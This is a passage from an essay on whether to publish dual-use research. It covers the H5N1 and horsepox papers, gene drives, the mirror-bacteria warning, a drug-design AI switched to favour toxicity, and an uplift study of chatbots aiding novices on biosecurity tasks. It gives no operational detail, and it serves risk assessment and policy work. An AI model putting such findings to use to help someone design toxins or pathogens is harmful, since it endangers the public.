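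The 12 members who voted for full publication may not all have thought it was the best choice. By the time they voted, redaction was no longer a practical option, so they could recommend publishing everything or nothing. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. Michael Osterholm, another member, complained that the presentations had been one-sided, though the board's director disagreed. NIH also ran the board and had funded the research, and many members depended on its grants. Michael Imperiale, who voted to publish both papers, said he had thought about this but had followed his conscience.

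*Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June. "Anyone and everyone" could now read how to make the viruses, in the words of GBH's *Journal publishes details on contagious bird flu created in lab* (2012). The attempt at secrecy had hidden nothing in the end, and the dispute had given the work months of extra publicity. It would be unfair to blame the board for all of that publicity, because Fouchier's talk in Malta had already started it.

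The board tried to prepare better for the next case. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four signs that a flu paper may need restriction:

- The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other defences are inadequate.
- A person could misuse the findings with little extra information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

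The third of these suggests that a delay could end once a defence was widely available. But the board left it to later discussions to design a system for controlled access, so an editor who found all four signs in a manuscript would have had the same problem as in 2011.

### Horsepox

In July 2017 *Science* reported that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues had built a horsepox virus from scratch. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, a disease that killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global campaign wiped it out. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, are officially allowed to keep the smallpox virus, and critics worried that the work would help someone get around that restriction.

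Several scientists and public-health experts wrote to the publisher of the journal *PLOS ONE* asking it not to publish the horsepox paper. The paper came out in January 2018, after the journal's committee unanimously decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to WORLD's *Home grown smallpox*. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) calls that assertion "woefully insufficient". In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) objected that the committee had not published its deliberations, so others could not learn from them.

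That October *PLOS Pathogens* printed four opinions on the affair, introduced by Coyne (2018) in *Horsepox*. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, defended their experiment. They accepted that a method for making horsepox could also apply to smallpox, but wrote that the world is full of talented scientists who "do not need a blueprint" to use earlier publications. They added that the work took advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They hoped the virus might become a safer smallpox vaccine and that the technique would help design viruses to attack cancer. They had asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper, and thought governments should control dangerous viruses rather than try to stop the technology. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, also saw no major change in the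 likelihood of smallpox returning, although he had been the paper's academic editor and was partly defending his own decision.

Inglesby answered some of these arguments well. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its own horsepox strain, so vaccine research had not required the experiment. It had not required publishing the method either. One stated benefit was showing that such a synthesis was possible, but Inglesby observed that this reasoning would justify creating almost any new danger to prove that it existed.

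### Who already knew?

In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focused more on the publicity than on whether the team should have done the work. He wrote that the principle was "hardly a secret" to anyone familiar with the field, since researchers had already assembled much larger genomes. But most people would not have connected that earlier work with dangerous viruses, and the news stories about horsepox made the connection for them. He told MIT News, in *Taming “information hazards” in synthetic biology research*, that alarmed critics, including himself, made things worse by describing the potential harm to journalists.

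Inglesby quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist and adviser to WHO, as saying that the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". This is compatible with Esvelt's view, because Endy was talking about the details and Esvelt about the general principle. The paper could therefore be a data hazard for a skilled reader, while the newspaper stories were an idea hazard for readers who had never thought about making viruses.

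The same gap between specialists and everyone else makes a warning useful. In 2002 American scientists reported building a poliovirus from scratch, and one of them, Eckard Wimmer, said it was meant as a warning about terrorists. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, write that the result surprised no expert but changed the policy debate, and companies that sold synthetic DNA began working out how to screen their orders. If nobody had explained the principle outside the field, officials would have had little reason to act. Wimmer's team might have had the same effect by briefing officials privately, though a briefing is easier to ignore than a demonstration.

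Esvelt wanted experts to examine risky plans confidentially before the experiments began, and he had taken advice before publishing on gene drives. Reviewers of the horsepox plan could have suggested demonstrating the technique on a virus with no deadly relatives, or testing horsepox as a vaccine without saying that the team had made the virus from scratch. The second option would have kept the idea from spreading, but it would also have misled other scientists about where the virus came from.

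Esvelt also argued that anyone who writes about the subject should be more cautious about citing hazardous papers, even public ones. Each author assumes that one more citation will do no harm, but together the citations make the dangerous details easy to find, and eventually the details reach Wikipedia. He called this a tragedy of the commons, in which many people each do something nearly harmless and jointly ruin something they share. In one paragraph he described some hazards that were already public and said he had deliberately left out the references.

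Leaving out a citation is reasonable for an obscure paper, which readers might not find any other way. It would do much less for the horsepox paper, which anyone could find by searching for the virus's name. Esvelt's article cites that paper, and MIT News opened its interview with him by stating what the experiment had cost. Leaving out citations also makes a warning harder for readers to check. An author can cite the policy debate instead, as Esvelt partly did, although a determined reader can still follow the debate back to the paper.

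### Rules and misuse since then

The disputes have changed American rules on research more than those on publication. In March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government told its agencies to identify and monitor the riskiest projects they funded. Five years later the health department adopted a special review for proposed experiments likely to create more dangerous pandemic viruses. The review panel later approved two H5N1 projects at the laboratories whose work had started the 2011 dispute, and officials did not release the risk reviews (University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*).

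In 2025 an executive order overrode a government rule that had made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of research funding. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues still described the way forward as uncertain. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, until a new policy was ready.

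Such measures work mainly through funding, and journals decide for themselves what to print. Inglesby warned in 2018 that this makes publication a poor stage at which to stop a dangerous paper, because several journals may reject it but only one has to accept it. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to editors as well as scientists.

There seems to be no public record of anyone using the 1918, H5N1 or horsepox papers to cause harm, though attackers rarely leave one. The risk may have grown since publication. The majority of the board approved Fouchier's paper partly because they judged that nobody could misuse the findings in the near term. But the paper will stay in print, and Noyce and Evans noted that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years.

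## Gene drives and mirror bacteria: taking advice before warning the public

In the disputes over virus papers, the argument about misuse began after scientists had done the experiments. Kevin Esvelt, who complained about this in the horsepox case, has twice helped start the discussion before the experiments. He and his colleagues asked experts in other fields what could go wrong before publishing on gene drives in 2014, and a larger group did the same before warning about mirror bacteria in 2024. They went public about gene drives because these looked easy to make but hard to do much harm with, and about mirror bacteria because these might do enormous harm but nobody could yet make one.

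### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the organism. In 2014 Esvelt and his colleagues described how to build one with CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA at a chosen place. Their method made it much easier for scientists to spread a genetic change of their choice.

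Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, for instance by making mosquitoes resistant to the parasite that causes it. MIT Technology Review has described a drive as a potential "doomsday gadget", because it could wipe out the species that carries it and might escape by accident. In *Editing Genomes Wisely*, a talk for the German Ethics Council, Esvelt (2018) pointed out that one person could in principle release a drive alone.

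The experts Esvelt had consulted nonetheless agreed that the technology would be difficult to misuse. He gives three reasons, the first being that a drive spreads slowly. It passes only from parents to offspring, and according to the slides for his talk, a thousandfold increase takes 15 generations or more. That would take centuries in people but might take only about a year in mosquitoes, so "slow" here mostly means that somebody would have time to react.

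The experts also expected that sequencing an organism's DNA would easily reveal a drive, though someone has to do the sequencing. Many commercial seed producers and animal breeders already test for foreign genes, so they would probably notice a drive aimed at their crops or livestock before it spread far. Countries without such centralised systems could be more exposed.

Finally, scientists could release another drive to overwrite the first. In 2014 this was more of a plan than a proven remedy. When the team announced its work, Esvelt described having "a working reversal drive on hand" as a precaution to take before any release, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *A genomics strategy for managing ecosystems*. A second drive couldn't bring back a population that had died out.

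These properties make a gene drive a poor weapon, because the attacker would have to wait and the victims would have time to notice and respond. The same properties offer less protection against accidents, which Esvelt seems to have worried about more. He feared that an accidental release would be "socially disastrous" because people would stop trusting the scientists involved.

The experts also agreed with the ethical argument that because a gene drive alters an ecosystem other people share, those people deserve a say early enough to influence the plan. MIT Technology Review's *Protect Society from Our Inventions, Say Genome-Editing Scientists* reported that ten scientists made a similar appeal in *Science* in 2014, asking for public discussion and more scrutiny by regulators. According to the Wyss Institute, Esvelt's team and the only other group that had published on CRISPR gene drives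 later assembled 26 experts who unanimously recommended laboratory safeguards.

Esvelt also estimated the harm secrecy could do, in an article printed by Healio (2018). He assumed that a gene drive could prevent half of all malaria cases, and that closed research had a 1% chance of delaying its approval by ten years. Half of the world's cases over a decade is roughly a billion, so a 1% chance of delay means an expected 10 million additional cases, of which he estimated 25,000 would be fatal. Both assumptions are guesses, but the calculation shows why he thought secrecy could be very harmful even if it was unlikely to delay approval.

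He did not think this reasoning applied to everything. He called gene drives a "comparatively low-risk field" in which to try out open research, and wrote that some ideas might be so hazardous that sharing them publicly in any form would be unwise. After horsepox, he proposed that experts from several fields, with no stake in the result, confidentially review research that might produce such ideas.

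This limit makes it hard for outsiders to judge early consultation. If experts advise a scientist to keep an idea secret and the scientist does so, nobody else hears about it. The known cases are therefore mostly those where the experts advised publishing or the author ignored their advice. Esvelt wrote that his team published "only after" consulting advisers, but he hasn't said what he would have done if they had found an easy way to use gene drives as a weapon.

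### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses left-handed building blocks for its proteins and right-handed ones for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None is known to exist, and evolution could not turn an ordinary bacterium into one, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

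A mirror bacterium would live much like any other, but the way it interacts with other organisms could make it dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror germ or respond too weakly. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that it could infect people, animals and plants, and they could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. Many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to eat it, and most antibiotics made by competing microbes might not work on it.

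The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were surer of some of their claims than of others. Viruses keep natural populations of bacteria down, and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" mirror bacteria would resist normal viruses. Nobody can be that sure how the immune system would respond, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test.

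The three reassuring properties of gene drives largely do not apply to mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could multiply within a single host without the host having to breed. Existing tests might miss them, and the warning's signatories knew of no way to remove them from the environment once they had spread.

### From an ambition to a warning

The idea of dangerous mirror life was already public. In 1992, after chemists had made the first mirror protein, a short letter in *Science* warned that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). *Wired* raised the danger again in 2010. Biologists mostly ignored both warnings because nobody was close to making a mirror organism.

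In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and German funders supported related work. Although the scientists had taken advice from ethicists, Glass recalled that there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room" to advise them on how the body fights bacteria.

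People more worried about mirror life began discussing it at about the same time. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since around 2016. Accounts differ on how it came to consider mirror life. Ornes writes that someone on its biosecurity team suggested the subject, and that in 2019 the funder began paying for Esvelt to study biological risks including this one. Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, describes Esvelt raising the concern with Open Philanthropy.

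In February 2022 Esvelt explained the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman couldn't find a mistake, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew, and none of them could reassure him. By late 2023 these conversations had grown into an organised effort by specialists to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Zimmer that they had all done their best to "shoot it down" and had failed.

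In the second half of 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, American research funders, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. Glass said they had reached the Chinese government indirectly and were "trying to not blindside anybody". On December 12, almost three years after Relman's dinner with Esvelt, 38 scientists in nine countries published their article in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report.

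This consultation was far more thorough than any before the horsepox or H5N1 papers, and it changed some researchers' plans before the public heard anything. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, told Zimmer that the discussions had led her and her colleagues to decide to abandon their work on mirror cells.

The 38 signatures don't measure opinion in the field, because people who remain unconvinced by a warning seldom sign it. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory has made some of the most advanced mirror molecules, did not sign and later became one of the main critics. The fact that Adamala and Glass changed their minds is better evidence than the number of signatures, because they had spent years on technologies that might lead to mirror cells and had every reason to look for a flaw in the argument.

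### The report's reasons for going public

The technical report has a short section near the front headed "Rationale for Public Release". It concedes that publication draws attention to a potentially destructive development, which is not always the best way to deal with a threat, but argues that secrecy would have been worse in this case.

The main argument is about scientists who mean no harm. According to the report, without a warning, ordinary research would probably have led to mirror bacteria within decades, because academics wanted to make them and funders were paying for the work. Some changes that would make a mirror bacterium more dangerous might also have seemed sensible to a researcher who only wanted it to grow well in the laboratory.

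The 2019 grant is good evidence for this. It also sets the case apart from those of al-Qaeda and H5N1, in which people feared that a reader would be an attacker. Here, many of the people who might have caused the disaster would have been glad to learn of the danger, as Adamala was.

It probably wouldn't have been enough for the group to write privately to the few laboratories and funders known to be interested in mirror cells. Glass told Ornes that the relevant chemists and biologists hardly knew of each other's progress, so letters would have missed people who didn't realise their work mattered. They would also have missed future students. A funder that turned down a proposal for secret reasons would have had trouble explaining its decision, and dozens of scientists could hardly have kept the subject quiet for decades. Szilard's private appeals to the French physicists had also failed, because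 they came from people the physicists had little reason to trust.

This justifies a public warning, but not necessarily one of 299 pages. The history suggests that a two-page statement telling researchers to stop wouldn't have worked, though it would have given an attacker less to read. The 1992 letter was such a statement, and the National Science Foundation funded the work anyway. Most of the 38 signatories say they were sceptical at first, and it took long technical discussions to change their minds. Readers also couldn't have checked an unexplained warning, which was Inglesby's complaint about the horsepox committee.

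The report's second argument is that disclosure would help well-meaning people much more than attackers, because the technical barriers are so high. Building a mirror bacterium within ten years would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, the international programme that first read out the human genetic code. It would require many skilled scientists, a large budget and unrestricted access to specialised supplies. An attacker would therefore depend on honest researchers to do most of the work first and on honest companies to sell the materials, and would lose their help if the warning persuaded them to stop. The report claims that disclosure gives attackers "very little actionable information" in the near term.

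This is convincing for terrorist groups. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientists, failed to make effective weapons from ordinary germs. A similar group could learn from the report that mirror bacteria would be devastating weapons and still be unable to make them. The rule proposed by Lewis and colleagues also favours disclosure here, since the few people who could act on the idea are sophisticated and could already have read about it in *Wired*.

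States are harder to dismiss. James Smith, one of the signatories, has estimated that $500 million to $1 billion might be enough to speed up the work, a sum many governments could afford. Governments sometimes start weapons programmes because they suspect that a rival has one, as the Soviet Union did after 1942. A frightening report could feed such suspicions, even though a weapon that would also kill the attacker's own people and crops has no obvious military use. This may be one reason the signatories wanted any research on countermeasures to be done openly, with international participation.

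George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the signatories, has also made the barriers sound much lower. He told Harvard Magazine that someone "sufficiently mischievous could start with what we've already published and run with it", in a passage quoted by Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Church was talking about the existing scientific literature, so the remark doesn't show that the warning itself helped anyone. He was also describing only a starting point, and most experts quoted on the subject expect mirror life to take between 10 and 30 years. Still, if he is right, an attacker needs less help from honest scientists than the report assumes.

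In 2012, a majority of the American biosecurity board used words similar to "near term" about Fouchier's paper. The qualification matters because the mirror-life report, like that paper, will still be available decades later. Its authors recognised this, and their third argument is that scientists and governments can keep the barriers high. Researchers would agree not to develop certain components that any mirror cell would need, and authorities would monitor purchases of critical materials.

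This is the least certain part of the rationale, because it relies on every capable country showing restraint for as long as the danger lasts. Members of the group acknowledged in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", and that if the technology became feasible, it was hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated attacker. The American experience with DNA orders is not encouraging either, since an executive order overrode the screening rule within a few years. A ban could also push the work towards countries with looser rules.

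On the other hand, scientists would give up much less by forgoing mirror bacteria than physicists would have by forgoing fission. Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. If they are right, a ban would be easier to keep because governments and companies would have little reason to break it. Unlike a retraction, a ban can also work even if people remember what they have read.

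The report adds that such measures would not restrict most useful research. The *Science* article recommends no new restrictions on making mirror proteins or DNA for medicine. Both documents do recommend limits on some of the steps between a single molecule and a living cell, but scientists disagree about which steps to limit. They disagree mainly about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala sees it as the natural place to stop. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016, because it could produce candidate drugs much faster.

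The last argument is that the discussion has to begin while the barriers are still high, because scientific progress will lower them by itself. A warning issued when mirror bacteria were a year away would have left no time to make rules and would have told attackers something they could use. The mirror-life group had years to check its case, whereas the H5N1 reviewers had a finished manuscript and a few weeks to decide. However, an early warning involves more guesswork.

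### Critics of the danger and of the date

The American Association of Immunologists paraphrased David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, as saying that the *Science* article gave readers "an inflated view of the danger" (*AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research*, 2025). He considered the long report more reasoned. He thought the article should have included more about how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a germ to cause disease, and how many drugs doctors have.

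The article says the analysis is "necessarily uncertain". But Perrin's complaint matters for anyone planning a warning, because far more people read the short version than the long one, and newspapers then shorten it further. Drexler had the same trouble when the public remembered grey goo and hardly anyone read *Nanosystems*.

Other critics doubt specific steps in the argument. Some point out that glycans, the sugars on cell surfaces, occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. One commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the body can make antibodies against all sorts of unnatural substances. The commenter gave less than a 1% chance that a mirror copy of a bacterium would be a meaningfully worse threat to people than the original.

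Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, at first thought the same. "Who cares if it's a mirror?" he remembered thinking, since the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind because cells must detect an invader and take it apart before the body makes most antibodies, and those cells also rely on molecules with a particular handedness. This explains how the defences might fail, but it can't show how badly they would fail in a living animal.

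Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive. He told Scientific American that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". The signatories had also worried about this, since a mirror bacterium couldn't digest much of the food around it, but they concluded that enough usable nutrients exist. Neither side can settle the matter by building one, but experiments with mirror molecules could narrow the disagreement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has listed questions that scientists could answer without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror cell. The centre's own computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

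Ellington also objected to the warning's timing, comparing it to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". But the group had named the harm in advance and wanted to rule out only one product of the technology, along with a few steps towards it. The comparison would be fairer if the group had proposed to ban mirror molecules altogether. Still, a funder nervous about mirror cells may well turn down harmless mirror chemistry too.

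In the most detailed criticism, published in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) drew on his own work to argue that mirror life is far off. His group took nearly four years to make one large piece of mirror protein, and a cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components, many of which nobody has fully described. Scientists can't even assemble an ordinary living cell from parts taken from other cells. Zhu suggested using the first such assembly as a checkpoint. He argued that there would still be time afterwards to write rules for mirror cells, and that the rules would be better because people would know more.

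Zhu's checkpoint is useful partly because it gives officials something definite to watch for. It assumes that the laboratory that reached it would announce the result and that governments would then act faster than chemists. The second assumption looks optimistic, because American officials were still arguing about how to screen DNA orders more than twenty years after scientists synthesized poliovirus. Zhu objected to the demand for early limits on research and funding, not to the warning itself. He wrote that early discussion of a new field can be constructive, and that banning dangerous organisms of either handedness "should be uncontroversial".

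### Did the warning advertise a weapon?

A warning that persuades a biologist may also persuade someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. The idea had already appeared in the 1992 letter and the *Wired* story, but they were obscure or speculative. In 2024 a group that included two Nobel laureates announced that it had tried to refute the idea and failed, and newspapers around the world covered it. The publicity created an attention hazard, much like the one Esvelt had blamed himself and other critics for creating over horsepox. A list of components to control is unavoidably a rough list of what a builder would need, although a competent specialist could have written most of it.

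If the sceptics are right that mirror bacteria would be feeble, this worry shrinks but doesn't disappear, since al-Qaeda also pursued weapons that American officials had oversold. But those officials had called germ weapons simple to make, whereas the mirror-life group consistently said that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would be extremely expensive to create, so a terrorist who believed the whole message would look for something else.

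Some people who work on biological risks have offered a further defence of warning the public about mirror life. Before 2024, they say, outsiders had to take much of the field on trust because experts would not describe the dangers that worried them most. This made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the experts were right, and even harder to care. Mirror life gave everyone one worst case to examine in public, and the policies it prompted might also help against dangers that remain secret.

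This benefit is real, but perhaps smaller than it sounds. Outsiders could already discuss the H5N1 experiments, or natural examples such as myxomatosis, a viral disease that once killed about 99% of infected rabbits. Mirror life is also an unusually convenient example because it would take years to build and offers few benefits, so almost nobody has to give up anything valuable to avoid it. People who learn about biological risk from this case may expect the next one to be as easy to talk about. The AI executive Dario Amodei has since used mirror life in his writing about misuse.

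### What had changed by late 2026

The Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies all held meetings on the warning in 2025. The National Academies' workshop included sceptics, and Ellington spoke in its closing panel, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that members of the group helped to found, has organised much of the discussion, with money from Coefficient Giving, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and others. It planned another international meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026.

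Funders acted sooner than governments. The Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said that they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, went less far, only adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. These decisions probably matter more than statements, because the dangerous work would be expensive.

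At a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology at Asilomar, in California, participants signed a statement urging that nobody create mirror life without convincing evidence that it would not be severely dangerous. A UNESCO bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026, a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General issued a brief on the risks, noting that recent progress with mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to build.

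None of this is binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland in February 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium, even on research that would lead directly to mirror life. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe said that many of the people she dealt with thought it was too early for rules, and asked how they would know when it no longer was. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) still described prevention as harder than readers might think. Only about ten people were working on the problem full time in late 2025.

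Scientists have changed course more clearly. The signatories believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and some of the projects funded around 2019 have shrunk or stopped. More than a dozen researchers, including Zhu, have begun drawing up voluntary commitments against creating harmful molecules or organisms of either handedness. Work on defences has also started. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on research that may make mirror life detectable, and the *Science* article had listed detection among the topics worth studying.

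It is hard to say how much of this required publication. Adamala gave up her project because of private conversations, and the group had briefed the main American funders before the article appeared. But if the warning had stayed private, UNESCO's committee could hardly have recommended a moratorium, and Perrin, Zhu and Ellington would have had no article to criticise. Their objections have already led to a list of experiments that might show whether the danger is as great as the group fears.

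There is no public sign that the warning interested any attackers. Two years is too short for that to be reassuring, because al-Zawahiri's message about germ weapons took longer to come to light, and did so only by luck.

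## AI tools: publishing evidence that a product could help an attacker

Nobody could yet make mirror bacteria when scientists warned about them, but people who build or test AI tools sometimes have to decide whether to publish evidence about software that already exists. In an early case from March 2022, Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a program for designing medicines could also design likely poisons.

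### Forty thousand candidate molecules

Urbina was a senior scientist at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that looks for treatments for rare diseases. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to tell a conference on weapons threats how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. "The thought had never previously struck us," the team wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

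The company's software generates molecules and scores them as possible drugs, normally giving lower scores to any that look toxic. For the conference, the team set it to favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known nerve agents, although the training data had included none, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) notes that the company made none of the molecules.

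Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they decided not to narrow the list or test anything on it. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought they were right to stop once they could show a potential threat.

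Urbina's team published because the rest of their field seemed as unaware of the danger as they had been. Urbina told Chemistry World that the team had looked for guidance on using machine learning ethically in chemistry and found none. He had also never seen a paper on predicting toxicity that discussed misuse. The team also worried that a single attack traced to such software could turn the public and investors against the whole industry. Drexler's opponents had feared losing their funding if they talked about the dangers of nanotechnology, but Urbina's team thought ignoring the danger was the bigger risk to their funding.

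The published article left out details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. Leaving them out dealt with the data hazard but not the idea hazard, and the idea was most of what a specialist needed. Urbina said his team saw how to do it within five minutes of discussing the question. Withholding the details therefore probably did little to stop anyone skilled enough to use them.

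Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, was surprised less by the finding than by how much it shocked drug designers. He considered the experiment a fairly natural one for anyone checking how people could misuse such a tool. If he is right, the builders of these tools learned more from the article than people already looking for ways to misuse them did, which is a good argument for publishing it. But the benefit was smaller than in the mirror-life case, where a warning could stop a well-meaning biologist from building a mirror bacterium without knowing the danger. No honest drug company would make a nerve agent by mistake, so the article could at most persuade companies to guard their software better. It suggested controlling access to such models, setting up a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and giving computing students more training in ethics.

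Officials welcomed the result. A member of the Swiss laboratory co-wrote the paper, and the team later briefed the White House's science office. Another co-author, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, hoped the work would be "a useful springboard for policy development".

### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Some journalists overstated the evidence. HotHardware's headline, *Researchers Claim An AI Developed 40K Lethal Chemical Weapons*, used the word "weapons" for what were only structures on a computer. The same article included a colleague's suspicion that a small company was trying to get publicity. In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, the medical researcher Chris Bassil complained of "doomsday headlines" in outlets from *Vice* to the *Financial Times*. He argued that AI alone had not produced miracle drugs and probably wouldn't produce apocalyptic poisons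 in the near term either.

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin made a similar objection in *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* (2022). She wrote that a list of chemicals did not mean that anyone could make them or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies use the same method and find few compounds worth producing out of millions. That comparison is a little too reassuring, because many drug candidates fail for being harmful, which would not rule them out as poisons. Her main point still holds, because the team had not checked whether chemists could make the molecules.

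Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, doubted that the result would matter much even if the molecules worked. He told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are already very toxic, so it wasn't clear that more toxic ones would make "any qualitative difference". Aum Shinrikyo's attacks support his view, because the group had a known nerve agent and still killed far fewer people than it hoped to. New molecules may matter more to the officials who keep lists of controlled chemicals, since they can't name a substance that nobody has thought of.

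Like journalists, the team exaggerated. It called the experiment "a computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons" (quoted by Cronin), but the experiment was a proof of concept only for proposing candidates. The article also said that getting such molecules made was "not necessarily a very big step", as Tech Brew reported, though nobody on the team had tried. This claim was the riskier one to get wrong, because a similar claim had caught al-Zawahiri's attention. Urbina was more careful in interviews. He said that some of the predictions would certainly be false positives, but he still thought the list might well contain something worse than known nerve agents.

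Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory often fails in practice. She thought new rules could be premature until someone had shown that the technology could readily lead to weapons. It is reasonable to ask for such proof of a scientific claim, but governments that require it before making rules may not get it until someone carries out an attack. The team could have provided it only by making and testing the poisons, which would have been much worse than publishing a warning.

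### Measuring uplift

Researchers can estimate, without making a weapon, how much a chatbot could help an attacker. They measure uplift, which is how much a tool or text increases a person's ability to do harm. An AI model's high exam score doesn't establish uplift, because a person might have found the same answers online or might not know what to ask the model. An uplift study gives similar tasks to people with AI and people with only the internet, then compares the results.

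Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared how 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments performed with and without AI. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, or SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with AI or without. The study used eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours.

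People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. In the paper's summary, the team writes that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of the odds of being right. Without AI, the novices were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, a probability of about 18%, which is close to the "over 17%" that the team reports. With AI, the novices were roughly three and a half times as likely to be right, but they were still wrong more than 80% of the time.

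The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the team had expert scores. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the questions were so hard that the experts mostly failed too. On one virology test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI. More surprisingly, the AI models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them.

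On the eighth set of tasks, AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's benefit on such a task may come from finding the right source. That would support Esvelt's advice to be careful about citing hazardous papers, but the evidence is weak because the team also made a mistake in the instructions for those tasks.

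### The case for publishing the result

In their impact statement, Zhang and colleagues call their result a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, because it shows that a general-purpose AI can supply expertise whose scarcity used to hold people back. They still defend publication, arguing that concealing the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk and slow work on safeguards, training and access controls. They say they reported only aggregated results and left out any operational detail that could help someone misuse the findings.

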